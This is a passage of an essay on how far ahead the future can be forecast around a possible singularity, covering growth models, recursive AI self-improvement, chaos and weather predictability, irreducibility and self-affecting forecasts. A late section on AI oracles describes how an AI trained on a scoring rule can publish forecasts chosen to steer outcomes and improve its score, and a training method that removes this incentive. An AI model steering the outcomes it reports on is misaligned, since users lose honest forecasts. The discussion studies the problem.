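S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 reflects the fact that additional researchers partly duplicate each other's work, and the −2.4 reflects how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To stay at that pace, it then has to grow 40% a year instead of the present 4%. Over a decade that comes to

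21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620 times today's effort.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could supply far more research effort than humans do. In their conservative scenario, once AI research effort matches the human total, it grows fivefold every year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

| Account | Pace, compared with today's | A ten-year view becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, a century in a decade | 10 times | 1 year |
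| Hanson, output doubling every three months | 60 times | 2 months |
| Kurzweil, in 2060 (compared with 2000) | 64 times | 8 weeks |
| Hanson, output doubling every three weeks | 260 times | 2 weeks |

The comparison is loose because an economy can double in size without new inventions, and inventions that transform people's lives may add little to measured output.

### The equation that reaches infinity

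In each of Hanson's periods the economy grows exponentially, so its doubling time stays the same until the next transition. Other people have fitted a hyperbola to the same long history. In a hyperbolic model the growth rate itself rises as the economy grows:

dY/dt = aY^(1+e).

Y is output, a is the growth rate when Y equals 1, and e measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If e is zero, growth is exponential. If e is positive, dividing both sides by Y^(1+e) and integrating from a starting output Y0 gives

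Y0^(−e) − Y^(−e) = e × a × t.

As Y grows without limit, Y^(−e) shrinks to zero. Output therefore becomes infinite at

t = 1 / (e × a × Y0^e).

With Y0 = 1 and a = 0.03, this happens after about 67 years if e is 0.5 and after about 56 years if e is 0.6. The table shows output up to that point.

| Years from the start | e = 0 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 40 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
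| 55 | 5.2 | 33 | 2,200 |
| Output becomes infinite | Never | Year 67 | Year 56 |

After twenty years, the two hyperbolic economies differ by only 3%, a small error for an estimate of historical output. By year 55, one is 66 times as large as the other. Forecasts from such a model depend mostly on the estimate of e, which the data can't determine precisely. Someone who has modelled long-run growth commented on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to an informal argument.

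The hyperbola also produces something very like Vinge's wall, because a forecaster who can see one doubling ahead never sees as far as the date when the curve becomes infinite. With e at 0.5, each doubling takes up 29% of the time left before that date. The forecaster therefore sees nearly 20 years ahead at the start, 3 years when ten remain, and three and a half months when one remains.

But no economy can produce infinite output, so growth has to stop following the equation before then. An energy shortage, a war, or people deciding they have enough might slow it. The equation includes none of these, so it provides no information about the decades after the date it predicts.

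Such departures have happened before. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) uses a famous 1960 model as a warning. It predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little over eight billion. World output has also departed from its curve. According to estimates in the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the first doubling after the year 0 took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15, but the next took 20.

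### Whether AI research can feed on itself

A future acceleration would need a cause strong enough to overcome whatever slowed growth after 1975. The leading candidate is AI that improves AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the total elasticity, which is how much faster researchers find better algorithms when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. It plays the same role as 1 + e in the hyperbolic equation. If it is above 1, progress accelerates even without more chips or people. If it is below 1, progress slows unless someone keeps adding chips or people.

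Two effects contribute to the total. Existing algorithms can make further improvements easier or harder to find. Better algorithms also produce more capable AI, which helps with the research. After rearranging the terms, Cunningham and colleagues get a condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

return to research × response of capability to efficiency × gain in research effort per unit of capability > 1.

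They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, and estimate the second term at 6.5. One more point on the index would therefore have to raise research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the real figure by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early in 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working four times as fast. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point added about 9%, well below the 15% the condition requires. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' claim is probably too high, which would make the true figure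 even lower.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the researchers believe the gain per point has been increasing. If it had risen steadily from zero, the latest point would be worth about twice the average, which is above the threshold. Two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" in *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note for METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities. They list many reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, but say they can't rule out a long and rapid one.

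*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback from AI improvements with the growing difficulty of further progress, using a number much like the reproduction number of an epidemic. When it is above 1, each improvement leads to later improvements that together are larger than the first. Watching how fast AI improves would not be enough to tell whether the number is above 1, because an AI industry can pass that level before anyone notices an acceleration, and can also progress rapidly for other reasons while staying below it.

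An acceleration might also stop soon after it starts. Suppose training an AI requires two processes that cost the same, and AI researchers can improve only one of them. If they make it a thousand times cheaper, the total cost falls by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind. They think rapid progress is more likely in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly, than in messier fields. The enhanced woman of 2060 might then see months ahead in software but decades ahead in house-building.

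### A surge instead of a singularity

Max More, a philosopher who contributed to Hanson's 1998 exchange, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He pointed out that even a very fast mind has to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money and persuade slower people to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the machines. He expected superintelligence to join the existing economy in the same way and speed it up gradually. If he was right, change would speed up, but people could still see further ahead than they could in a Singularity.

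Hanson added the economic objection that doing calculations in half the time makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises output once but does not by itself make output grow faster every year afterwards. Computers had made engineers much more effective for decades without speeding up the improvement of chips, because chips became harder to design.

Thorstad gives figures for how much harder ideas have become to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteenfold, and chipmakers kept up their progress only by spending far more on research. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. He adds that if only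 nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can be sped up, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

Recent economic statistics somewhat support the slower view. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied productivity, meaning how much output economies get from a given amount of labour and capital. Across countries and periods, they found that productivity rises by amounts that do not get larger as it grows. They also found that assuming this pattern gives useful long-term forecasts, while assuming exponential growth does not. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it takes 100 years to double and another 200 to double again. A forecaster who could see one doubling ahead would then see more years ahead as time passed. But the statistics come from economies in which people did the research, so they are weak evidence about what happens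 if the supply of researchers grows extremely fast.

Politics could also slow things down. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to most of these objections. Their model allows for ideas becoming harder to find. They argue that the average pace of progress doesn't depend on the slowest field, so mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly even if particle physics couldn't progress until the next accelerator was built. AI scientists could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on designing the rest.

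They then suppose that physical work and equipment account for 30% of research and do not grow. By their formula, a century of progress in a decade would then require roughly 7,400 times today's effort, up from about 620 times. That is still far less than the ten-million-fold increase they expect.

The reply assumes that more thinking can make up for missing experiments without limit, which is false if some experiments are strictly necessary. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher assumption, that additional researchers quickly run out of things to do until earlier experiments finish. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5% a year to only about 20%. This is still more than ten times as fast, but they concede that the case is no longer clear if ideas also become harder to find.

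The ten-million-fold figure is doubtful too, because it counts increases in computing power and efficiency as additional researchers. The engineers' reported gains are a more direct measure, although they come from AI that assists people instead of replacing them. Those gains were fourfold over more than a year, while MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year.

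Construction time also limits the pace. A new power station or high-tech factory usually takes one to three years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in ten months. If automated factories could build copies of themselves in two years and used three-quarters of their capacity to do so, their number would double about every two and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse think robots might eventually multiply much faster, since a population of fruit flies can double its total weight in less than a week.

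Thorstad's case is strong against growth that keeps accelerating until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, but weaker against a more modest burst of progress. He grants that declining research productivity may not seriously hinder discoveries "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. Even a modest burst would shorten forecasts considerably. An economy that doubled every two and a half years would grow six times as fast as today's, so a ten-year view would shrink to 20 months.

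### When enhanced people could keep pace

Hanson has described a future in which minds easily keep up with faster change. In *The Age of Em*, he imagines that an economy of "ems" (human brains emulated on computers) might double every few weeks. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he argues that most ems would think so fast that they could experience a working life of a century or more before the economy doubled. What they learned when young would remain relevant until they retired.

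Multiplying a mind's speed by the economy's doubling time gives the length of a doubling as that mind experiences it.

| Mind | Speed | Economy doubles every | Doubling as experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person today | 1 | 15 years | 15 years |
| Ordinary person among ems | 1 | 1 month | 1 month |
| Enhanced person among ems | 10 | 1 month | 10 months |
| Em | 1,000 | 1 month | 83 years |

An em experiences slower economic change than anyone does today, while an ordinary person in the same economy sees it double twelve times a year. To experience change at today's rate, that person would have to think 180 times as fast as people do now. Someone whose enhancement stops at ten times human speed will experience faster change than people do today once the doubling time falls below 18 months.

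Ems could buy more speed as computers became cheaper, so they could speed up along with the economy. Biological brains would probably lag behind, since embryo selection takes a generation to produce an adult and an implant still has to work with neurons. If ems or similar machines drove the growth, the people best able to follow it would be those who had become such machines.

According to a summary of *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, so a mind a thousand times as fast as a human one would need about a thousand times as much hardware. Long-distance communication would also seem slower to it. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes at least a ninth of a second to go from London to Sydney and back, which such a mind would experience as nearly two minutes.

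Even an em that keeps pace cannot foresee much calendar time. If it can foresee one doubling of an economy that doubles monthly, it can foresee one month. That month may feel like a lifetime to the em, and it may find its own future as foreseeable as people find theirs now. But the state of the world twenty years later would be 240 doublings away if growth continued at that rate, which no economy could sustain for so long.

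The delays that hold back a fast thinker would often slow the rest of the world too. If inventors have to wait for a drug trial, forecasters have that same time before the drug changes anything. The view ahead shortens most where changes can be made quickly but their consequences take years to appear. For example, fast AIs could redesign a financial system or rewrite a country's laws in an afternoon. An enhanced person might read every line by evening and still need years of data to learn how the changes had affected people.

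## Limits on prediction that intelligence does not remove

The need to wait for data is one of several obstacles that a forecaster can't overcome by being more intelligent. Nobody can write down a discovery before making it, measure the present exactly, or always calculate an outcome faster than it happens. Philosophers, meteorologists and mathematicians have argued for such limits. Most of them are less restrictive than they seem, and a more intelligent forecaster could still make somewhat better predictions within them.

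### Discoveries that nobody has made

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows laws we can use to foretell its course. In outline:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

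The second step rests on a point of logic. If someone could state today a theory that scientists will first discover in 2065, that person would already have discovered it, so scientists could not first discover it in 2065. Popper claimed that no scientist, calculating machine or society of interacting predictors could scientifically predict its own future results. His claim would cover enhanced humans working with AI, because they would be a society of this kind.

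The argument rules out stating the content of a future discovery, but we can still estimate how likely it is that someone will make one. In 1980, a mathematician could have bet that somebody would prove Fermat's Last Theorem by 2000 without having any idea how. (Andrew Wiles completed the proof in 1994.) If mathematicians have been solving 2% of the open problems of some kind each year, the chance that they will solve a particular one within 25 years is about

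1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%.

Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen under certain conditions. His conclusion about history is therefore too strong if predicting includes giving good probabilities.

Estimates of this kind work best for problems that people already know about. A 1930 list of open problems in physics would not have included splitting the uranium nucleus with neutrons, because nobody discovered the neutron until 1932. The general idea of "atomic bombs" existed, since H. G. Wells had put them in a 1914 novel, but nobody had a good basis for estimating when they would be built or what they would cost. Anyone forecasting in 1930 how the great powers would behave in 1960 would have needed rough estimates of both.

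Popper's argument applies only to a forecaster's own future knowledge. A teacher can often predict what a student will work out next, and AIs that kept a discovery secret could predict when people would make it themselves. Enhanced people could likewise foresee many discoveries that ordinary people would have made later. But the most important discoveries after a singularity would probably come from the most advanced minds, and those minds could not state them in advance either.

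### Errors that grow

Someone who knew every relevant law of nature would still have to measure the present. In a chaotic system, small errors in that measurement grow exponentially. If the initial error is d and the growth rate is L, the error after time t is d × e^(Lt). The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches D, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Solving for the time gives

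horizon = (1 / L) × ln(D / d).

Suppose errors double every two days, so that L is about 0.35 per day. Each halving of the initial error then adds only one doubling time to the useful forecast, as the climate science blog RealClimate (2008) explains. Measuring a million times more precisely adds

2 × log2(1,000,000) ≈ 40 days.

Even that gain may be hard to achieve. If the forecaster gets the extra precision by averaging independent readings, precision grows only with the square root of the number of readings. A hundred times as many readings would make the average ten times as precise and extend the forecast by less than a week. Extending it by the full forty days would take a trillion times as many.

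The same formula allows predictions much further ahead when errors grow slowly. The orbits of the planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take millions of years to double. In 1989 the astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's present position would make it impossible to predict where in its orbit the Earth will be in about 100 million years.

If errors in a forecast of who owns the world's wealth doubled every five years, measuring the starting conditions a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by a century. In a world that changed ten times as fast, it would extend it by a decade. But nobody knows how fast such errors really grow, or whether they grow at a steady rate. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) pointed out that we can deduce from the theory of the weather that predictability will decay, but not how quickly. Meteorologists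 got their first estimates by running simple models twice from slightly different starting points. Historians have no model of a society that is nearly as good, and they can't run a real one twice.

Some historical events seem to depend on very small causes. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody in 1870 could have made a measurement that predicted the sex of those three children.

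### Weather with a fixed horizon

Lorenz found that in a fluid with motions of many sizes, such as the atmosphere, there may be a limit to how far better measurements can extend a forecast. The formula for the horizon implies no such limit. Errors in the smallest motions grow fastest and then spread to larger ones. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), he concluded that motions of each size can be predicted for only a finite time, provided that the energy doesn't fall off too quickly towards the smaller sizes. With the values he chose, the limit was about an hour for individual clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns.

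A simple sum shows how the limit arises. Suppose an error takes five days to spread to the weather systems we care about from motions half their size. In the standard theory of turbulence, each earlier step, from motions half as large again, takes about 63% as long. The total is

5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.2 + … = 13.5 days.

Someone who could measure all motions down to a thousandth of the size of those weather systems could forecast 13.4 days ahead. Better instruments could add only about three more hours, however good they were.

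In *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, Palmer (2024) describes the real butterfly effect as a fixed time horizon for prediction that remains no matter how small the initial uncertainty is. Palmer and two mathematicians wrote in *The real butterfly effect* (2014) that it was still an open question whether the basic equations of fluid motion have this property, though weather models and real forecasts suggested that the effect occurs in practice. They also found that the effect is intermittent, and that forecasters can predict when it will occur by running a model many times from slightly different starting points. A better forecaster could therefore at least know which forecasts to trust.

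AI has reopened the question of how far ahead the weather is predictable. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) compared six AI models with a conventional physics-based model. They reduced the uncertainty in the starting conditions in stages, to a thousandth of its present level. In the physics model, the forecast horizon grew steadily until the uncertainty was about a tenth of today's, then levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Some of the AI models showed no limit. Others did, but it was caused by numerical noise in the computation, and for two of them the noise disappeared on a different kind of processor. Selz and Craig concluded that physics models are more reliable for answering this question.

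Vonich and Hakim (2025) are more optimistic in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast, an AI weather model, to make its forecasts match the actual weather of 2020. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and the best forecasts still had some skill after 33 days. They argue that such starting conditions could hardly exist if small errors always ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks.

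But Vonich and Hakim needed to know the later weather to find those starting conditions, so they couldn't find them in real time. The adjustments also partly compensated for GraphCast's own faults. At four days, they reduced GraphCast's error by 62%, but they reduced a different AI model's error by only 21%. The result is a good reason to doubt that two weeks is the limit for predicting large weather patterns, but it doesn't give forecasters a way to predict further ahead.

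Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, explain why AI models can forecast well while missing the butterfly effect. Their training data leave out small, fast motions. The models learn how those motions usually affect the large ones, without tracking them or inheriting their errors. In a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, an AI trained on all of them at short intervals reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of an AI trained only on the slow variables at longer intervals. Among versions of a real weather model, the one that moved forward a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, and the one that moved an hour at a time for only 2.0 days.

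*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four newer AI models and recommends building more physics into them. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that this could make forecasts less accurate. Likewise, an enhanced forecaster who can keep ten times as many details in mind may do best to ignore most of them.

### Outcomes with no shortcut

Even perfect measurements don't help if the calculation takes too long. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with much less work than following it step by step. His favourite example, Rule 30, starts with a row of white cells with one black cell in the middle. In each later row, a cell is black if either the cell above and to the left is black or at least one of the cells directly above and above to the right is black, but not both.

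The rule is simple, but the pattern below the first black cell looks random. The obvious way to find the colour of the middle cell in row one million is to work out about half a trillion other cells first. When Wolfram offered a prize in 2019 for settling whether a much faster method exists, nobody had found one or proved that there is none. Under a different rule, where a cell becomes black when exactly one of its two upper neighbours is black, the middle cell is white in every row after the first, so we can skip the calculation.

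If a process is computationally irreducible, even a superintelligence could predict its outcome only by simulating it step by step. A fast computer could still simulate a slow process before it unfolds, as in weather forecasting. Irreducibility becomes a serious obstacle when the process already runs on the fastest available hardware, for instance when an enhanced person tries to foresee what an economy of AIs will do.

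An irreducible process can also have predictable features. In the first million rows of Rule 30, very close to half of the middle cells are black, so someone who can do no better than Ana's 50% on individual cells can still predict the total almost exactly. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some irreducible systems of this kind follow simpler rules when cells are grouped into blocks, including one system that can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Wolfram's idea therefore gives little reason to think that everything people care about in the post-singularity decades will be irreducible, even if most of the details are.

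David Wolpert, another physicist, proved in 2008 that mutual prediction has a limit that faster computers can't remove. His "inference devices" include anything that someone can set up to answer yes-or-no questions about the world, whether it predicts, observes or remembers. Suppose two such devices, A and B, could each predict the other in full. Then:

1. We ask A whether B will answer yes.
2. We ask B whether A will answer no.
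3. If A is right, the two answers are the same.
4. If B is right, the two answers are different.

The two devices can't both be right. The proof requires only that we can ask both questions at once, so it holds no matter how intelligent the devices are or whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

Wolpert's theorem rules out a world in which several superintelligences all foresee each other completely, even before anyone acts on a forecast and changes the outcome. It does allow one forecaster to predict another perfectly, as long as the second can't do the same to the first. It also allows both to be right about nearly everything else, such as next year's harvest. Greater intelligence might let a forecaster predict others without being predicted in return, but an enhanced person living among stronger AIs would more likely be the one whose answers the others could predict.

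### Learning without new evidence

Rewriting one's own mind is supposed to be the quickest way to become superintelligent. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that it would do little for prediction without new data. He models an intelligent system as a reasoner that uses Bayes' rule to update its belief in a hypothesis H after seeing data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D).

The system could improve its predictions in four ways. It could apply Bayes' rule more accurately, until the calculation was exact. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with a better prior, P(H), its belief before seeing the data, but without evidence it would have no grounds for choosing one. Or it could collect better data, which has no obvious upper limit but requires interacting with the outside world.

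Suppose an enhanced forecaster in 2040 has two theories of how AIs will treat property, and all existing records fit both equally well. If she starts at 50% for each, even perfect reasoning would keep her at 50%. If each later year brings evidence that is twice as likely under the first theory, she would reach 67% after one year and 97% after five, but she can't have that evidence in 2040.

Benthall's argument is sound for an ideal reasoner that has already considered every hypothesis and drawn every conclusion from its data, but real minds are far from that. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein explained the discrepancy 56 years later with general relativity, a hypothesis that earlier astronomers hadn't thought of. An enhanced person might find many such explanations for existing data.

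Claims about how much data a task needs have also been badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10^30 years of data. AI models now do it with about 40 years. The estimate assumed that forecasters would look for past weather almost identical to today's, but a neural network can generalise from weather that is only similar, including weather in other parts of the world.

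Neil Lawrence argues that no mind can predict with infinite precision, just as no workshop can cut metal with infinite precision. This is a convincing reason to expect a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict, but it doesn't show where that limit is or how close to it people are now.

One reply to both men is that an advanced civilisation would collect much more data. It could have sensors in every field and factory, live records of every transaction, and automated laboratories running experiments day and night. Intelligent systems could also use what they had learned to design better instruments. Benthall accepts that better data would help, but leaves open how hard it would be to get.

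New data would help some forecasts more than others. A single good experiment can show that a theory is false and improve every forecast that relied on it, but more precise measurements of a chaotic system extend a forecast only by the time it takes errors to double a few times. Rival governments and AIs might also hide some of the most useful information.

Forecasters also need to find out whether they were right. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes research by the psychologist James Shanteau on which professions develop real expertise. Weather forecasters and chess masters do, partly because they get quick, clear feedback on similar tasks. Intelligence analysts face a different problem each time and often never learn whether their judgement was correct. In 2060, more sensors could make predicting the next month's politics more like predicting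 the weather, but a forecast about events 25 years away would still take 25 years to check.

### What stays predictable

All these limits most affect forecasts of individual events and exact details. Averages, totals and upper or lower bounds often remain predictable for much longer.

| Easier to foresee | Harder to foresee | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Average sea temperature over a month | Rain on a particular afternoon | Small, fast changes largely cancel out |
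| Number of deaths in a large country next year | Who will die | Individual accidents and illnesses are mostly independent |
| Whether someone will solve a known problem | The solution | Stating the solution would mean having found it |
| The greatest possible number of 50-year-olds in 2065 | What they will do all day | Their births are already in the past |

Weather forecasters can predict further ahead when they predict in less detail. *Living with the butterfly effect*, an article from the ECMWF, Europe's main weather forecasting centre, reports that forecasts can beat historical averages more than two weeks ahead, especially when they cover larger areas and longer periods. The centre could predict months ahead the monthly sea temperatures linked to El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific.

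An average is predictable only while the conditions that produce it stay much the same. In 2020, a new virus raised deaths in the United States by nearly a fifth from the year before. Average temperatures in 2065 will depend partly on what people and AIs do to the climate. Lorenz pointed out in the 1960s that people affect the atmosphere by building large lakes and clearing forests, so calling the atmosphere deterministic implies that human behaviour is deterministic too.

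Predicting averages also depends on the individual cases being fairly independent. If a million investors each toss a coin to decide whether to sell their shares, we can be confident that between 49.8% and 50.2% will sell. If a million copies of one AI read the same news and reason the same way, either all or none will sell. A post-singularity economy run by a few widely copied minds could therefore have fewer predictable averages than today's, even with far more participants. Its forecasters would have to understand those few minds individually, though testing one copy would reveal a lot about the others.

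Whether humans will own most of the world's wealth in 2065 depends partly on the sum of many separate gains and losses, so no single bankruptcy or inheritance would change the answer. But a court ruling or treaty that let AIs own property could affect trillions of dollars at once. A forecaster in 2060 would therefore learn more by studying the few people and AIs who could make that decision than by measuring everybody's savings more precisely.

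## When forecasters are part of what they forecast

The few people and AIs who could decide whether AIs may own property would probably read forecasts about that decision and might change their plans in response. They would also make forecasts about voters, rivals and each other. Wolpert's theorem rules out forecasters who all foresee each other completely, and even partial foresight becomes harder when the people and machines being forecast can react. Enhancing everyone at once would make forecasters better, but each would also have to forecast cleverer minds.

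### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast is self-defeating if making it known makes it less likely to come true, and self-fulfilling if making it known makes it more likely. Drivers who hear that a road will be jammed take another one, so the jam may never form. When depositors hear that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, which causes the bank to fail.

A forecast can change what it predicts even if the forecaster never publishes it. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) gives the example of an insurer who turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver realises that the insurer expects another accident, drives more carefully, and may prove the insurer wrong. Even forecasts in astronomy can affect their outcomes, since predicting a comet's return could lead someone to intercept and destroy it.

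Can a forecaster allow for these reactions and still be right? Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, showed that it is often possible. Suppose that p is the published probability of a chip shortage. The higher it is, the more chips manufacturers make, so that

chance of a shortage = 0.9 − 0.5p.

If the forecaster publishes a 90% chance of a shortage, the actual chance falls to 45%. If the forecaster publishes 45% instead, the actual chance is 67.5%. The published forecast p matches the actual chance only when p = 0.9 − 0.5p, which gives p = 0.6, or 60%.

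Such a forecast is called a fixed point, and at least one exists whenever the outcome's probability changes continuously, without jumps, as the forecast changes. That probability is at least 0% when the forecast is 0% and at most 100% when the forecast is 100%, so the two must be equal at some point as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%.

Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, Palacio-Vera (2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know exactly how people respond, including how far they believe the forecast. If the manufacturers give the forecast only half as much weight, the formula becomes 0.9 − 0.25p and the fixed point moves to 72%. If the forecaster still publishes 60%, the chance of a shortage is 75%.

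Greater intelligence could help a forecaster estimate the response. But if the manufacturers have also become more intelligent, or have handed their decisions to AIs, records of how they used to respond may be misleading.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging for groups with enough "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, as drivers do when avoiding a jam. He contrasts them with "trackers", who do what they expect others to do. If there are enough hermits and they learn from their mistakes, behaviour settles at a stable level, and a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it.

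Trackers create a different problem because they may have several fixed points. If everyone trusts a forecaster who gives a bank a 2% chance of failing, depositors leave their money there and the bank is safe. If the same forecaster says 95%, they withdraw it and the bank probably fails. Either forecast could be accurate. An AI that everyone consulted in 2060 could have an excellent record in such cases even though its choice of forecast determined the outcome.

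### When every published number is wrong

Some responses have no fixed point. Scriven objected to Simon that voters may react suddenly when a forecast passes 50%, because that is where the expected winner changes. Suppose 52% of voters support a candidate, but some of them, making up 4% of all voters, want to encourage her without electing her. If the forecast puts her above 50%, they desert her and she gets 48%. If it puts her at 50% or lower, they stay and she gets 52%, so no published percentage will be right.

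Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses a very narrow class of data. An enhanced forecaster with far more information might therefore have more private insight but be unable to publish a correct forecast.

Computer scientists now study these problems as performative prediction, the forecasting of outcomes that the forecast itself influences. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives an example where the chance of an event is always one percentage point above a forecast of 50% or less, and one point below any higher forecast. No single forecast can match the actual chance, but a forecaster can match it on average by choosing between 50% and 50.1% with equal probability. The event then has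 a 51% chance half the time and a 49.1% chance the other half, so the average forecast and the average chance are both 50.05%.

Perdomo proved that algorithms can learn forecasts that are calibrated in roughly this sense however people respond, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in the response. This takes many rounds of publishing forecasts and recording what happens, but no advance information about how people will respond. Making the error ten times smaller generally takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Forecasting weekly sales could provide enough rounds, but whether AIs gain the right to own property might be settled only once.

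These calibrated forecasts can also be useless. In Perdomo's example, the forecaster always says roughly 50% and gets a Brier score of about 0.25, as bad as Ana's shrug. Always saying 0% would reduce the event's chance to 1% and earn a nearly perfect 0.01. Always saying 100% would score equally well by making the event almost certain. The forecaster therefore gets the best score by making the outcome easy to predict.

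This weakens a safeguard for people who rely on AI oracles, which is that the Brier score normally rewards honesty. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a post on the Alignment Forum, discusses why this can fail when forecasts affect the outcome. In the chip example, the expected score is

0.9 − 2.3p + 2p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.575. An AI trying to get the best score would publish 57.5%, knowing that this would make the real chance 61.25%.

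A follow-up paper, *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* (Treutlein and Hudson, 2023), describes a different way to train such an AI. Developers adjust it as if its forecast had no influence on the outcome, which removes the reward for steering the outcome. The AI then moves towards a fixed point, 60% in this case. When there are several fixed points, as with the bank, someone still has to choose which one the AI should publish.

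### The person who refuses to be predicted

Keeping a forecast secret prevents people from reacting to it, unless they can work it out for themselves. Scriven imagined someone who cares more about proving a forecaster wrong than about which option they end up with. This person also knows everything the forecaster knows and can do the same calculations before having to choose. Scriven argued as follows:

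1. Suppose the forecaster's information implies that the person will choose option A.
2. The person has the same information, so they can work out that the forecaster expects A.
3. They choose something else, so the forecast is wrong.
4. The forecaster's information therefore can't imply a correct forecast of the choice.

Anticipating the trick and reversing the forecast doesn't help the forecaster, because the person can work out that reversal too. Scriven concluded that psychologists could never predict everything that other psychologists do. He thought we might still explain a human choice perfectly afterwards, even though nobody could have inferred it beforehand.

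In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven had tacitly assumed that the forecaster and the person avoiding prediction could both finish their calculations. But each has to work out what the other will calculate, so the more computing one does, the more the other needs. Lewis and Richardson compared this to an arms race in which two countries may never reach levels of armament that satisfy both.

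Suppose, for illustration, that each side needs at least twice as much computing power as the other to finish.

| Forecaster's computing power | Avoider's computing power | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | The forecaster predicts the choice |
| 40 | 100 | The avoider defeats the forecast |
| 100 | 80 | Neither finishes, and the forecaster has to guess |
| 1,000 | 800 | Neither finishes, and the forecaster has to guess |

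For any forecaster, there could be a person with enough computing power to avoid being predicted, and for any person trying to avoid prediction, there could be a forecaster with enough computing power to predict them. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims but deny that they establish Scriven's conclusion that some possible person would be unpredictable to every possible forecaster. Such a person would have to be able to calculate without end.

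I find their reply convincing. In the last row, general enhancement gives both sides ten times as much computing power, and the result doesn't change. Giving the extra power only to the forecaster would have made the choice predictable. An enhanced person would therefore be better at predicting people who had not been enhanced, but would lose that advantage to AIs with more computing power and equally good data.

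### Unpredictable on purpose

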